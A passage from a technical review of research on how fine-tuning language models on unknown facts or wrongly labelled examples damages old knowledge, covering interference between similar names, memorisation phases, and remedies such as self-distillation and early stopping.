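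The peak came after one or two epochs in Kaplan and colleagues' study, compared with 5 to 10 in the original study, but these counts are not directly comparable. Kaplan and colleagues made about 1,000 updates per epoch, compared with 48 in the original study, and used a learning rate five times as high. Events happened in the same order in both studies, but the epoch at which to stop training in one cannot be used for the other.

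They also fine-tuned the smallest model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses. Accuracy on held-out HighlyKnown facts was 82.1% before training, peaked at 86.9% after the third epoch and was 79.5% after the fifth. This is weaker evidence than the main experiment. There were only 229 test questions, so the fall from the peak amounts to about 17 answers, and the final score is only six answers below the start. Measuring the fall from the highest of several noisy readings also makes it look larger.

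These experiments extend the result to other models, but they are not fully independent. Zorik Gekhman is an author of both papers, and the main experiments share a dataset and a grading method.

### Where other experiments differ

Other studies also find that training on unknown facts is harmful, but they disagree about how many unknown facts it takes and when the harm appears. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled what the model knew by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university subject and university. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of these people, then used half of the 2,000 for known training questions and the other half for test questions. The remaining 1,000 people were unknown to the model.

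They then fine-tuned the model on all four kinds of question, with all the facts of one kind unknown. When the birth years were unknown, accuracy on test questions about birth years was 25.2%, compared with 54.9% when all the training facts were known. Accuracy on death years fell only slightly, from 65.0% to 61.8%. The other three kinds gave similar results. When they repeated the test with real questions from EntityQuestions, accuracy fell by an average of 37% on the kind with unknown facts and 3% on the others.

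Dang and colleagues replaced between 5% and 100% of the known facts of one kind with unknown ones to see how the damage depends on quantity. When they kept the remaining known facts of that kind in the training set, accuracy fell slowly at first, then sharply once unknown facts dominated. When they removed them, even a few unknown facts did severe damage. Some of this may reflect the lack of known examples to train on, but the result fits the downward bend in the scores of Gekhman and colleagues, whose mixtures contained some known facts of every kind unless the whole set was unknown. The overall share of unknown facts may therefore predict the harm poorly if they are concentrated in one subject.

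Dang and colleagues also tested the effect of the number of updates, adding the questions through continued pre-training. With 16 examples per update, accuracy on birth years was 65.5% when all the facts were known and 56.0% when the birth years were unknown. With one example per update, and so many more updates, accuracy was 41.9% and 1.9%. The extra updates lowered accuracy even without unknown facts, though by much less, so a long run needs a control without unknown facts.

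The timing of the damage is less settled. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned for only three epochs, and they describe 20 epochs as enough for the model to acquire most of its training facts, so the damage had apparently begun well before the model had learned the unknown ones. Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues report something similar in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025). When they fine-tuned a model on new individuals, its performance on individuals from pre-training dropped rapidly, while it learned the new facts more slowly. Mixing some of the old facts back into the training data helped only partly.

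This looks like the reverse of what Gekhman and colleagues found, where unknown examples were almost harmless until the model had fitted many of them. Part of the explanation may be that their model was also learning an answer format. Learning the format can raise accuracy on old facts and hide a simultaneous loss of knowledge, so that accuracy falls only when the loss becomes larger than the gain. The damage would then start before the peak. However, removing the unknown examples barely changed the early-stopping score, which limits how large the hidden loss could have been in their mixtures.

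A small number of unknown facts may also affect abilities other than recall. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) tested fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Models learned new facts best from a mixture of Unknown and HighlyKnown examples, but did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Adding a few unknown facts to a very large set of HighlyKnown examples or paraphrases could also substantially lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With so few unknown facts, the repetitive training data may have lowered the scores as much as the new knowledge did.

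The effect is harder to measure when models write long answers. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split instruction responses into individual claims and tested whether Qwen 3 4B could recall each one before training. They then trained the model on versions of the same dataset in which all, half or none of the factual claims were known. When the model wrote biographies, the evidence supported 51.8% of its claims if all the training claims had been known, 39.5% if half had been and 39.1% if none had been. Accuracy therefore fell by 12.3 points when half the claims were unknown but only another 0.4 points when all of them were, so the effect was not linear.

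Refusals explain at least part of this pattern. The model trained only on known claims declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies, compared with 13 and 4 for the other two models, although all three training sets contained the same 302 refusal examples. Declining to write about obscure people raises the accuracy of the remaining biographies. That model also produced the fewest supported claims, 2,679 against 4,268 for the half-and-half model, so its higher accuracy does not show that it retained more of its old knowledge.

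## Why does accuracy on old knowledge fall after its peak, and what prevents it?

The runs without unknown facts are good evidence that learning them lowers accuracy on old knowledge, but they do not show how. Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations, and more than one of them could be true.

One possible explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model to make up plausible answers, because it rewards the model for answering every training question, including those it has no basis for answering. The model then also makes up answers to questions it could have answered correctly. If this is right, all unknown facts should do about the same harm, whatever names they contain.

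Another possible explanation is that the model runs out of capacity. A network has a fixed number of weights, and once it is nearly full, it can store new facts only by overwriting old ones. Accuracy on old facts should then fall further as the number of new facts grows, and the loss should be spread fairly evenly across them.

According to the interference explanation, networks represent similar names in similar ways, so an adjustment that stores a fact about one name also changes what the model retrieves for others like it. If this is right, the harm should be concentrated on old facts that resemble the new ones, and new facts unlike any the model already knows should do almost no harm.

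### Harm to unrelated questions

The main evidence for the habit explanation comes from the seven kinds of question that Gekhman and colleagues kept out of training. When the model learned answers it hadn't known to questions such as "Where is X located?", it got worse at questions such as "Who founded Y?", although the facts have no obvious connection. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model was probably learning to give answers that its existing knowledge does not support.

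However, the harm was less than half as large as on the trained kinds of question, and a general habit of guessing doesn't explain the difference. Guessing explains wrong answers to questions the model can't answer, but accuracy also fell on HighlyKnown questions, which test facts the model knows well, and it is unclear why guessing would cause that.

Interference might also affect unrelated questions that look alike. Dang and colleagues tested this with reasoning tasks about their invented people, such as naming the academic field that a person's university subject belongs to. For each task, they wrote variants that changed the wording, the meaning or both. They measured how much worse the model did after training on the original task with unknown people instead of known ones. Accuracy fell by 25.6% on the original task. On variants with similar wording, it fell by 18.8% if the meaning was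 the same and 16.6% if it was different. On variants with different wording, it fell by 6.7% and 5.9%. The harm therefore spread mainly to tasks with similar wording, and short trivia questions have many words in common.

### Invented places

To separate the explanations, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest of their three models on invented answers to one kind of question, which country a place is in. They varied the number of new facts from 1,000 to a million and used two kinds of place name. For one kind, they recombined tokens from real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and discarded any result that was already a real place. The other kind was a random identifier such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both conditions used the same question wording, with randomly chosen real countries as answers.

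The model learned all the new facts in every run. With a million name-like places, accuracy on held-out known facts fell by 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points, however many facts there were. Replacing the countries in the answers with invented names or random labels made little difference. At a million facts, accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with name-like places and by about 4 with random identifiers. The drop therefore depended on the name in the question and hardly at all on the answer.

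A general habit of guessing does not easily explain this, because both conditions required the model to answer the same number of questions without any basis. The model may have learned to guess only about strings that look like identifiers, but a habit that spreads to similar strings would be hard to distinguish from interference.

A lack of capacity is also unlikely to have caused these losses, since a million facts should need about as much room with either kind of name, and the model may have been far from full. Choosing one of 200 countries takes about 7.6 bits of information, so a million such facts take less than 8 million bits, and the model has 1.5 billion weights. Capacity could still matter in a model close to its limit.

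Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like place with random identifier tokens. They trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind.

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities before training | Loss of held-out accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
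| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Similarity here means the cosine similarity between internal representations in the network's last layer. It is 1 if two representations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Kaplan and colleagues measured it before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning cannot have created the pattern. The four kinds of name came in the same order at every layer except the earliest ones. If similarity had nothing to do with the losses, there would be a 1 in 24 chance of the two columns lining up this well.

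It is less certain whether similarity in representations or in tokens matters, because the names with the most similar representations also share the most tokens with real names. Kaplan and colleagues tested only old facts of the same kinds as the training facts, so their results do not show whether interference or a habit of guessing explains the harm to unrelated questions.

### Changes inside the network

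If interference is the cause, learning name-like places should disturb the representations of real ones. In the runs with 10,000 new places, Kaplan and colleagues measured how far the network's middle-layer representation of each held-out name drifted from the original, as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two. Average drift rose to about 5% in the first epoch with both random identifiers and name-like places, presumably because the model was learning the answer format. It then stayed at 5% with the random identifiers but rose to 11% with the name-like places.

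The similarities among the old places changed, and the old places moved away from the new ones, as if the new places had formed a cluster that pushed the old ones aside. Drift and forgetting occurred together in these runs, but that alone does not prove that the drift caused the wrong answers.

Language models are usually transformers, which alternate between attention layers that move information between tokens and feed-forward layers that process each token's representation separately. The feed-forward layers seem to hold much of the factual knowledge, and in *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet and colleagues trace most of the loss of old knowledge to them. They trained a small transformer on biographies of 64,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 to 16,000 new people. Its knowledge of the old people collapsed within the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning, and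 the collapse was worse when there were more new people.

One explanation for the slow learning of new facts is overconfidence. Before fine-tuning, the model already gave confident wrong answers about people it had never seen. This tendency appeared in pre-training just as the model began to learn facts about individuals. It needed many updates to overcome these errors, and it lost much of its old knowledge during those updates. A model fine-tuned instead on people it had rarely seen in pre-training showed no such collapse, and its accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

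The attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning on new people. Zucchet and colleagues also reproduced the main results in a tiny network with no attention layers, which learned to link 8,192 random vectors to 30 possible answers. This supports their conclusion that new associations corrupt old ones in the feed-forward layers. However, a lack of capacity could also explain the tiny network's results, since the 8,192 pairs contain about 40,000 bits, more than one for each of its weights.

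Dang and colleagues put more emphasis on attention. In their models, attention to the person's name fell as the share of unknown facts rose, and they suggest that the model relied too much on the surrounding words as a result. To test this, they added a penalty for changing the output of the attention layers. The penalty greatly reduced the harm, both on the type of question that had included unknown facts and on real-world questions. But on the real-world questions, attention to the key name fell further with the penalty than without it, so weaker attention to the name can't be the whole explanation.

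Kaplan and colleagues found that accuracy fell even when the attention weights did not change. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, the model ended with 78.2% accuracy on held-out known facts, almost the same as the 78.0% after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Milan and Bergadena

Kaplan and colleagues use a simplified model of memory to explain why overlap should cause forgetting. Each subject x has a key k_x, a list of d numbers that represents its name. Each answer y has an output direction u_y, also a list of d numbers. The memory is a matrix W, which is the sum of one product u_y k_xᵀ for every stored fact. For a question about Milan, the network multiplies W by Milan's key and compares the result with each output direction, which gives every possible answer a score:

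s_y(Milan) = u_y · W k_Milan

The model gives the answer with the highest score, which for Milan is Italy at first. Real keys overlap, so each stored fact adds a little to the scores for other subjects. If all keys were at right angles to each other, the other facts would not affect Milan's scores.

Suppose that the model now trains on the invented fact that Bergadena is in Greece. One training step changes the memory by

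ΔW = η (u_Greece − ū) k_Bergadenaᵀ

Here η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the output directions, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each answer. The step pushes the output for Bergadena towards Greece and away from the model's current guesses. To find its effect on Milan, we multiply by Milan's key:

change in s_y(Milan) = η × [u_y · (u_Greece − ū)] × (k_Bergadena · k_Milan)

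The part in square brackets is the same for every old place, so only the final factor, the overlap between the two keys, depends on Milan. If the keys have length one, this overlap is their cosine similarity.

For example, suppose that Italy scores 2 higher than Greece for Milan, and that one training step raises Greece's score relative to Italy's by 1 for Bergadena. If the overlap is 0.7, the same step raises Greece's relative score by 0.7 for Milan, and after three such steps the model will output Greece as Milan's country. If the overlap is 0.05, this takes more than 40 steps.

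When the model learns many places in different countries, the pushes partly cancel. Kaplan and colleagues show that the size of the typical remaining disturbance is limited by the square root of S, the sum of the squared overlaps between Milan's key and the keys of all the new places. If m is the lead of the correct answer before fine-tuning, then approximately

chance of forgetting = g(m ÷ (η √(S/d)))

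where g is a decreasing function. Forgetting becomes more likely with more new facts, more overlap or a higher learning rate, and less likely when the correct answer has a larger lead.

This would explain why accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less reliably. The two larger models lost 18 to 19 points on MaybeKnown facts, compared with 11 to 12 on HighlyKnown ones. It would also explain why held-out accuracy levels off after the model has learned the new facts. Once the model gives Greece a probability near 1 as the location of Bergadena, ū nearly equals u_Greece, and further training on that fact changes almost nothing.

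The derivation makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Each new fact contributes one small, separate step.
- The keys do not change during fine-tuning, although the drift measurements show that they do.
- The output directions are random, and the disturbances approximately follow a normal distribution.
- No two new facts have the same answer, and none of the new answers is also the answer to a held-out question. The experiments violate both conditions, since a million places share a limited number of countries.

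Kaplan and colleagues therefore use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much. Even the order is wrong in one comparison if we use the similarities they measured in the last layer. S is at least 200,000 for a million random identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45, but cannot exceed 10,000 for 10,000 name-like places. The formula thus predicts more forgetting from the random identifiers, but accuracy on old knowledge fell by at most 4 points with them and by 10.3 points with the name-like places.

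The last-layer similarities must overstate the overlap that matters for recall, perhaps because all the representations share a large component. The derivation doesn't specify which layer to use. For now, the measured overlap is reasonable for ranking different kinds of new facts in training sets of the same size, but not for comparing sets of very different sizes.

### What a decline measures

The model memorised up to a million facts about random identifiers with perfect accuracy, and its held-out accuracy hardly fell. Memorisation can therefore happen without a decline, so a developer can't take a flat held-out curve as evidence that the model has memorised nothing.

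Accuracy can also fall before memorisation, as it did in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments. The held-out curve measures damage to other knowledge, including damage that only makes facts harder to recall, and it depends on which knowledge the researcher tests. The same run could show a steep decline on facts about cities and almost none on facts about chemical elements. If the held-out facts have little in common with the new ones, the curve may stay flat while the model loses untested facts.

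The peak does not mark when memorisation starts, either. Making the new names less similar to familiar ones could delay or remove the peak without changing how many facts the model memorises.

### What the remedies give up

Several methods reduce the damage, but most also stop the model from learning new facts. The table compares results for Kaplan and colleagues' smallest model at the end of training on real facts.

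| Method | Unknown training facts learned | Held-out known facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Unknown facts removed | none | 95.8% |
| Training attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

**Early stopping** is the simplest remedy. In the same experiment, held-out accuracy peaked at 93%, so stopping there would have avoided most of the damage. However, the model would not learn most of the new facts, and the developer needs a development set that tests old knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues also point out that different tasks may peak at different times, in which case no single checkpoint suits them all.

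**Removing the unknown examples** protects well-known facts best and lets training continue safely for longer. It requires sorting the data first, which takes a lot of work for short questions and is harder for long texts. The model doesn't learn the removed facts, and it misses examples that could have taught it to admit uncertainty. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Meta's Llama 3 models took a similar approach by aligning their instruction data with what the models had learned in pre-training.

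**Relabelling the unknown examples** as "I don't know" keeps them in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues tried this with a training set in which half the examples were unknown. The model answered 61.8% of the questions it attempted correctly, both at early stopping and after 50 epochs. With the original labels, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% between those two points, but that model attempted every question.

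The model's accuracy on the questions it attempted stayed at 61.8%, but the share it attempted fell from 58.7% to 55.6%. It therefore answered 36.3% of all test questions correctly at early stopping and 34.4% at the end, fewer than the ordinary model did at either point. However, it also gave far fewer wrong answers, about 21% of all questions at the end compared with the ordinary model's 61%. This is preferable if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

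The result does not settle which explanation is right, because relabelling removes both the reward for guessing and the new facts that could interfere with old ones. Interference might also explain why the model attempted fewer questions over time, if learning to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar names also affected its responses to similar familiar names.

**Training only the attention layers** lets the model learn the answer format but almost no new facts. It also slightly lowers accuracy on the known training facts, to 94.6% from 99.0%. When Kaplan and colleagues trained other parts of the network, held-out accuracy generally fell as the model learned more unknown facts. Freezing weights therefore seems to help mainly by preventing the model from learning new facts.

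The paper is inconsistent about which weights to freeze. According to one appendix, training all the attention weights does not prevent forgetting, and only one of the four weight matrices in each attention layer should be trained. But in the paper's results for the smallest model, training all four matrices gave higher held-out accuracy than training any one of them.

**Self-distillation** is the only method in the table that comes close to preserving both old and new knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the answer format, and saved a copy called the teacher. They then trained on known and unknown facts together, with an extra penalty whenever the model's output probabilities differed from the teacher's. The loss was

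total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × difference from the teacher

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, held-out accuracy ended about 2 points below its peak, compared with 15 points in ordinary fine-tuning.

The teacher does not predict the new answers, so the penalty partly works against learning them. The model can still learn them because a correct answer only needs to become the most probable one, and the other answers can keep roughly the same relative probabilities. A stronger penalty protected old facts better but slowed learning. The method also takes extra computation because the teacher has to process every training example. In the two larger models, held-out accuracy was about 95%, only 2 to 3 points below the runs without unknown facts.

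Keeping the weights close to their earlier values was much less effective. The best such method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to weights that seem important for old knowledge. It reached 82.6% held-out accuracy while the model learned new facts almost as well as usual. A stronger penalty raised accuracy to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts. A possible reason, based on the memory model, is that a penalty on the weights limits the size of each change regardless of which old facts overlap with the new one, while a penalty on the outputs acts directly on the scores that interference would alter.

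In another test with 10,000 name-like places, Kaplan and colleagues applied the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position. Forgetting fell from about 10 points to 3, as it did with the full penalty. Applying the penalty to 76 random tokens had no benefit. The most probable tokens presumably include the competing answers, such as other countries.

**Repeating old facts** also helps. In *How do language models learn facts?*, it helped the model recover from the early drop but did not prevent it. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts, then on known facts amounting to 20% of the data, and its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples together gave worse results. The late examples also helped with kinds of facts they did not include, so they must do more than refresh particular answers.

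Training on old facts late in the run could weaken the new ones, so a developer who wants to keep both should continue measuring accuracy on the unknown training examples. A model can also forget facts simply because training continues on other data. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted invented passages into the pre-training of OLMo models. The probability of the correct completions rose after each insertion and then fell, faster after exact repetitions than after paraphrases.

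### A test on ordinary instructions

Kaplan and colleagues also tried two of the remedies on the Alpaca instruction data. After five epochs, accuracy on held-out HighlyKnown facts was 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training, compared with 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. The model answered 13 more test questions correctly with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, and only two more with attention-only training than with self-distillation.

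To check whether the remedies made the model worse at following instructions, they had a larger language model compare its responses with reference responses to 200 instructions. After four epochs, the judge chose the fine-tuned model's response 50.5% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning, 52.3% with self-distillation and 47.2% with attention-only training. Before fine-tuning, the figure was about 39%, varying by two points when they repeated the evaluation. Self-distillation's small lead over ordinary fine-tuning is therefore probably noise, but attention-only training may leave the model somewhat worse at following instructions than ordinary fine-tuning does.

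Kaplan and colleagues measure each method's accuracy loss from the highest score in any run, which ordinary fine-tuning reached in its third epoch. They report losses of 7.4 points for ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 for self-distillation and 0.9 for attention-only training. Held-out accuracy with the last two methods was highest in the final epoch, so neither run declined after its own peak.

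## What happens when training labels contradict what the model knows or can work out?

The new facts in the experiments above were mostly true, or concerned places and people new to the model, so few of them contradicted what it had learned. They also left some doubt about where a correct answer came from, because a model may have already learned a fact that repeated prompting fails to bring out. Researchers can remove this doubt by replacing some labels (the answers a training set gives for its examples) with wrong ones picked at random. A model can give these wrong answers more often than chance only if it has memorised them.

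### Three curves and a chance level

The researcher knows which labels are wrong, so they can draw three curves from the training set. The correct-label curve shows accuracy on the examples with correct labels. The planted-label curve shows the share of wrong labels that the model reproduces. Lin and Bradic (2021) call this share the memorisation ratio in *Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins*. The true-answer curve shows how many of the wrongly labelled questions the model still answers correctly.

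Suppose a training set gives 7,143 as the sum of 3,012 and 2,473. If the model answers 7,143, that counts towards the planted-label curve. The correct sum, 5,485, counts towards the true-answer curve, and any other answer counts towards neither. The training set never gives 5,485 as the answer to this sum, so the true-answer curve works like a test score even though it uses training questions.

A model that ignores the planted labels will still match a few of them by accident. If there are C possible answers, the wrong labels are spread evenly over the C − 1 wrong ones, and the model gives the true answer to a share a of these questions, then the share it matches by accident is about

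(1 − a) ÷ (C − 1)

With ten possible answers and a = 46%, this is 6%. Only a planted-label score above this level is evidence of memorisation.

### The clean phase

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit et al., 2017) reported that neural networks learn simple patterns before they fit noise. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021), Tänzer, Ruder and Rei tested whether BERT, an early pre-trained language model, does the same. They shuffled up to half of the labels in CoNLL-03, a standard dataset, and fine-tuned BERT on it to find the names of people, places and organisations in text.

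BERT's training on partly mislabelled data had three phases. During fitting, scores on the training and validation (development) sets both rise quickly. During settling, both stay level for several epochs. During memorisation, the training score rises again while the validation score falls. In the settling phase, BERT gave most of the mislabelled words their true labels, so it matched the planted wrong labels less often than random guessing would. With 30% of the labels wrong, its validation score in this phase was only 0.9% lower than with the original labels.

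The settling phase seems to depend on pre-training, since the same network did not show one when it started from random weights. The planted errors were also easy to find during training. Tänzer and colleagues grouped the examples by loss alone, and this picked out the wrong labels with an F1 score above 90%. (F1 combines the share of true cases that a method finds with the share of its finds that are right.)

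Lin and Bradic found similar phases in a network that learned to tell cats from dogs with 20% of the labels wrong. Test accuracy rose until about epoch 20, stayed level until about epoch 40 and then fell. The planted-label curve was lowest at about epoch 20 and began to rise before about epoch 40, so memorisation was under way before test accuracy fell. The curve also jumped after epoch 75, when a scheduled cut in the learning rate let the network fit many more wrong labels. A sudden bend in such a curve can therefore come from the training schedule.

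### Wrong sums

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, followed all these curves on a task where the model can work out the true answer. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers and gave 2,000 of them (5%) wrong answers. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the true digit in that position, so correct addition could not produce any part of it. They measured accuracy on the first digit only, because it largely determines the rest. When they supplied the correct first digit for a sum whose wrong answer the model had memorised, the model completed the correct answer almost perfectly.

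By step 4,000, about 200 passes through the data, the model gave the true first digit for nearly all the wrongly labelled sums. Elsewhere, the paper reports a figure near 100% as early as step 1,000. The share of true answers on these sums closely matched accuracy on the 10,000 validation sums. After step 5,000 that share fell, and the share of answers matching the planted labels rose to nearly 100% by the end of training at step 12,000.

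Overall training accuracy would hide most of this. At step 4,000 the model agreed with about 95% of the training labels, and at the end it agreed with nearly all of them. A developer would see accuracy rise by about five points, even though the model had gone from right to wrong on 2,000 sums.

Validation accuracy stayed high throughout, unlike accuracy on held-out known facts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that the other 38,000 sums kept training the model on the rule that the validation sums require, whereas isolated facts share no rule. The share of wrong labels must matter too. Du and colleagues found similar results with 2% and 10% wrong labels but expect generalisation to collapse at some higher share.

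A repeat of the experiment used questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training data include the facts that Drew mentors Adam and has a crush on Helen. The model again gave the true answers to wrongly labelled questions first and learned the wrong labels later, although its accuracy measured against the true answers never reached 100%.

### The true answer inside the model

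A model that outputs a planted answer may still compute the true one. Du and colleagues checked this in the addition model with the logit lens, which passes the internal representation after each layer directly to the output step to show what the network would answer if it stopped there. For the memorised sums, layer 2 gave the true first digit about 50% of the time and the planted one about 10% of the time. Layer 3 almost always gave the planted one.

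The 50% may reflect only a partial sum at layer 2, because the thousands digits of the two numbers are enough to get the first digit right half the time. The only other thing needed is whether the hundreds carry over. The two-fact questions have no such shortcut, and a probe trained on layer 5 representations recovered the true answer to more than 30% of the memorised ones, compared with 5% for guessing.

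The planted answers even seem to depend on the model's reasoning. When Du and colleagues erased the mentor's identity from the internal representations, the model became much less likely to give the planted answer to the question about Adam, although a model could store that answer without working out who his mentor is. The erasure reduced correct answers to validation questions more, so memorisation used this intermediate step but did not rely on it entirely.

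The addition model memorised the planted wrong answers by making small exceptions to its existing patterns. For example, the training set gave 3,536 + 4,028 as 6,108 instead of 7,564. One neuron responded strongly to sums in certain ranges both before and after memorisation, but its response to this sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18. When the researchers gave the feed-forward neurons of the finished model the values they had at step 1,000, the model's preference for the planted answers dropped sharply and validation accuracy returned to 100%.

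### Errors made by people and programs

People and programs make labelling mistakes that follow patterns, unlike the random errors that are convenient for experiments. *NOISEBENCH* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) collected six erroneous sets of labels for the same 5,885 sentences from CoNLL-03. The labels came from experts, crowd workers (with two ways of combining their answers), a match against databases, a set of hand-written rules and a language model. The share of wrong labels ranged from 5.5% to 45.6% across the sets, as measured by F1 against a corrected version. *NOISEBENCH* also paired each set with a simulated one containing random errors, in which each type of name was confused with each other type about as often as in the real set.

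They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a pre-trained model, for 100 epochs and compared its predictions on the training sentences with both the erroneous and the corrected labels. With simulated errors, its predictions matched the corrected labels more closely in the early epochs, and it fitted the errors later, as BERT had. With real errors, its predictions matched the erroneous labels more closely throughout the run. A smaller model and one with random initial weights also fitted real errors immediately.

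Merdjanovska and colleagues call this immediate memorisation, but storing individual labels is only one possible explanation. Crowd workers labelled the word "Swiss" as a place in "Swiss Grand Prix", and they may well have done the same elsewhere. A model that learns this habit will repeat it in new sentences, which is generalisation from the annotators' errors. The test scores are consistent with this explanation. After training on corrected labels, the model reached an F1 of 94.0 on a corrected test set. Random errors at a rate of about 6% lowered this only to 93.7, but the experts' errors, at nearly the same rate, lowered it to 89.8. If the model had merely stored the errors one by one, the experts' errors should not have lowered the score so much more than random ones.

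A researcher could test this by holding out some of the sentences that the same annotators labelled. If the model reproduces the annotators' errors on those sentences, it has learned a pattern in the errors. The experts' labels are the original CoNLL-03 labels, so the data that Tänzer and colleagues treated as clean presumably contained real errors of this kind. Their curves would not show whether BERT fitted these errors from the start.

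Early stopping helped little against real errors. Across the six erroneous sets, the model averaged 74.4 after ordinary training and 75.1 when the researchers used the test set itself to pick the best epoch. It scored 84.7 when they trained it only on the sentences with entirely correct labels.

### When the wrong labels come first

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order even with random errors. They trained small two-layer networks on modular arithmetic, mostly addition that keeps only the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The networks trained on half of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Early in training, the planted-label curve rose slightly faster than the correct-label curve. This happened with several training algorithms, and the gap was wider when fewer labels were wrong. The networks quickly fitted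 the whole training set, but test accuracy improved substantially only much later, a delay known as grokking.

Their explanation concerns the way each update combines the examples. A gradient is the direction in which a change of weights would alter the loss fastest. Liu and Lu used full-batch training, where every update follows the combined gradient of all the examples. Write G_c for the gradient of the correctly labelled examples and G_w for that of the wrongly labelled ones. The progress per example in each group is then proportional to

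correct labels: G_c · (G_c + G_w) ÷ number of correct labels

wrong labels: G_w · (G_c + G_w) ÷ number of wrong labels

Early in training, the gradients from the correct and wrong labels partly opposed each other, but both groups still improved. For example, if an update reduces the total loss by 90 units on 900 correct labels and by 20 units on 100 wrong ones, most of the progress is on the correct labels, but the average loss falls by 0.2 per wrong label and only 0.1 per correct one. The formulas do not guarantee that wrong labels improve more per example, since a smaller group also tends to produce a smaller gradient.

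With small batches, each update uses different wrong labels, so a step that helps the model memorise one batch rarely helps with the next. Liu and Lu therefore expect the early lead to weaken or disappear.

They also report the effect on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but this evidence is weak. With 5% of the labels wrong, the network matched 10.87% of the planted labels after the first epoch and had an accuracy of 2.86% on the correct ones. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other nine digits, a network with that accuracy would match 10.8% of them by chance. In the second epoch the network matched 6.47%, compared with 6.0% expected by chance. The figures with 20% wrong labels are just as close to chance, so the network may not have memorised any planted labels in these two epochs. The arithmetic results do not have this problem, because chance matches there are below 1%.

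Like the transformer in *Reason to Rote*, these networks had learned a rule that didn't show in their outputs. They solve modular addition with weights that rise and fall in waves across the 113 numbers. Liu and Lu separated each neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies and kept only the strongest. After this filtering, even networks trained with 80% wrong labels could reach near-perfect test accuracy. The method requires knowing in advance what a solution looks like, and removing whole neurons without that knowledge helped much less.

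### Why the experiments disagree

The table compares the conditions. "From scratch" means that training started from random weights.

| Experiment | Source of the wrong labels | Model | What the model fitted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tänzer and colleagues | Random shuffling | Pre-trained BERT | Correct labels |
| Du and colleagues | Random | Small transformers from scratch | Correct labels |
| Merdjanovska and colleagues, simulated | Random, at realistic rates | Pre-trained XLM-RoBERTa | Correct labels |
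| Merdjanovska and colleagues, real | People and programs | Pre-trained XLM-RoBERTa | Wrong labels along with correct ones |
| Liu and Lu | Random | Two-layer networks from scratch | Wrong labels, by a small margin |

The contrast between real and simulated errors is the easiest to explain. Merdjanovska and colleagues used the same sentences and model for both and roughly matched the error rates, so the difference most likely comes from patterns in the real errors. A clean phase requires the errors to be harder to learn than the correct answers, and systematic errors may not be harder.

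Pre-training cannot fully explain the clean phase, because the transformers in *Reason to Rote* had one without being pre-trained. Pre-training probably helps when the task relies on general knowledge of language, as finding names does.

The two arithmetic studies differ in how easily the network can find the rule. In ordinary addition, the thousands digits give the first digit half the time, so a network can improve quickly by learning a rough rule. In modular addition, Liu and Lu presented each number as a separate symbol, and a partial solution helps the network little. Until the network finds the rule, a correct answer such as 100 + 20 = 7 is as arbitrary to it as a planted one, so it has to memorise both kinds, and there is no reason to expect it to learn the correct ones first.

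Batch size may also contribute. Each update used about a twentieth of the training set for the addition model and all of it for the modular networks. Nobody seems to have varied batch size and the ease of the rule separately, so it is unclear how much each matters. Du and colleagues do not claim that generalisation always comes first.

### Learning from a weaker model

Wrong labels also arise when one model labels the training data for another. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used this to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels, used it as a teacher to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger student model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on the true labels as a reference, which they call the strong ceiling. Their measure of success is

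gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

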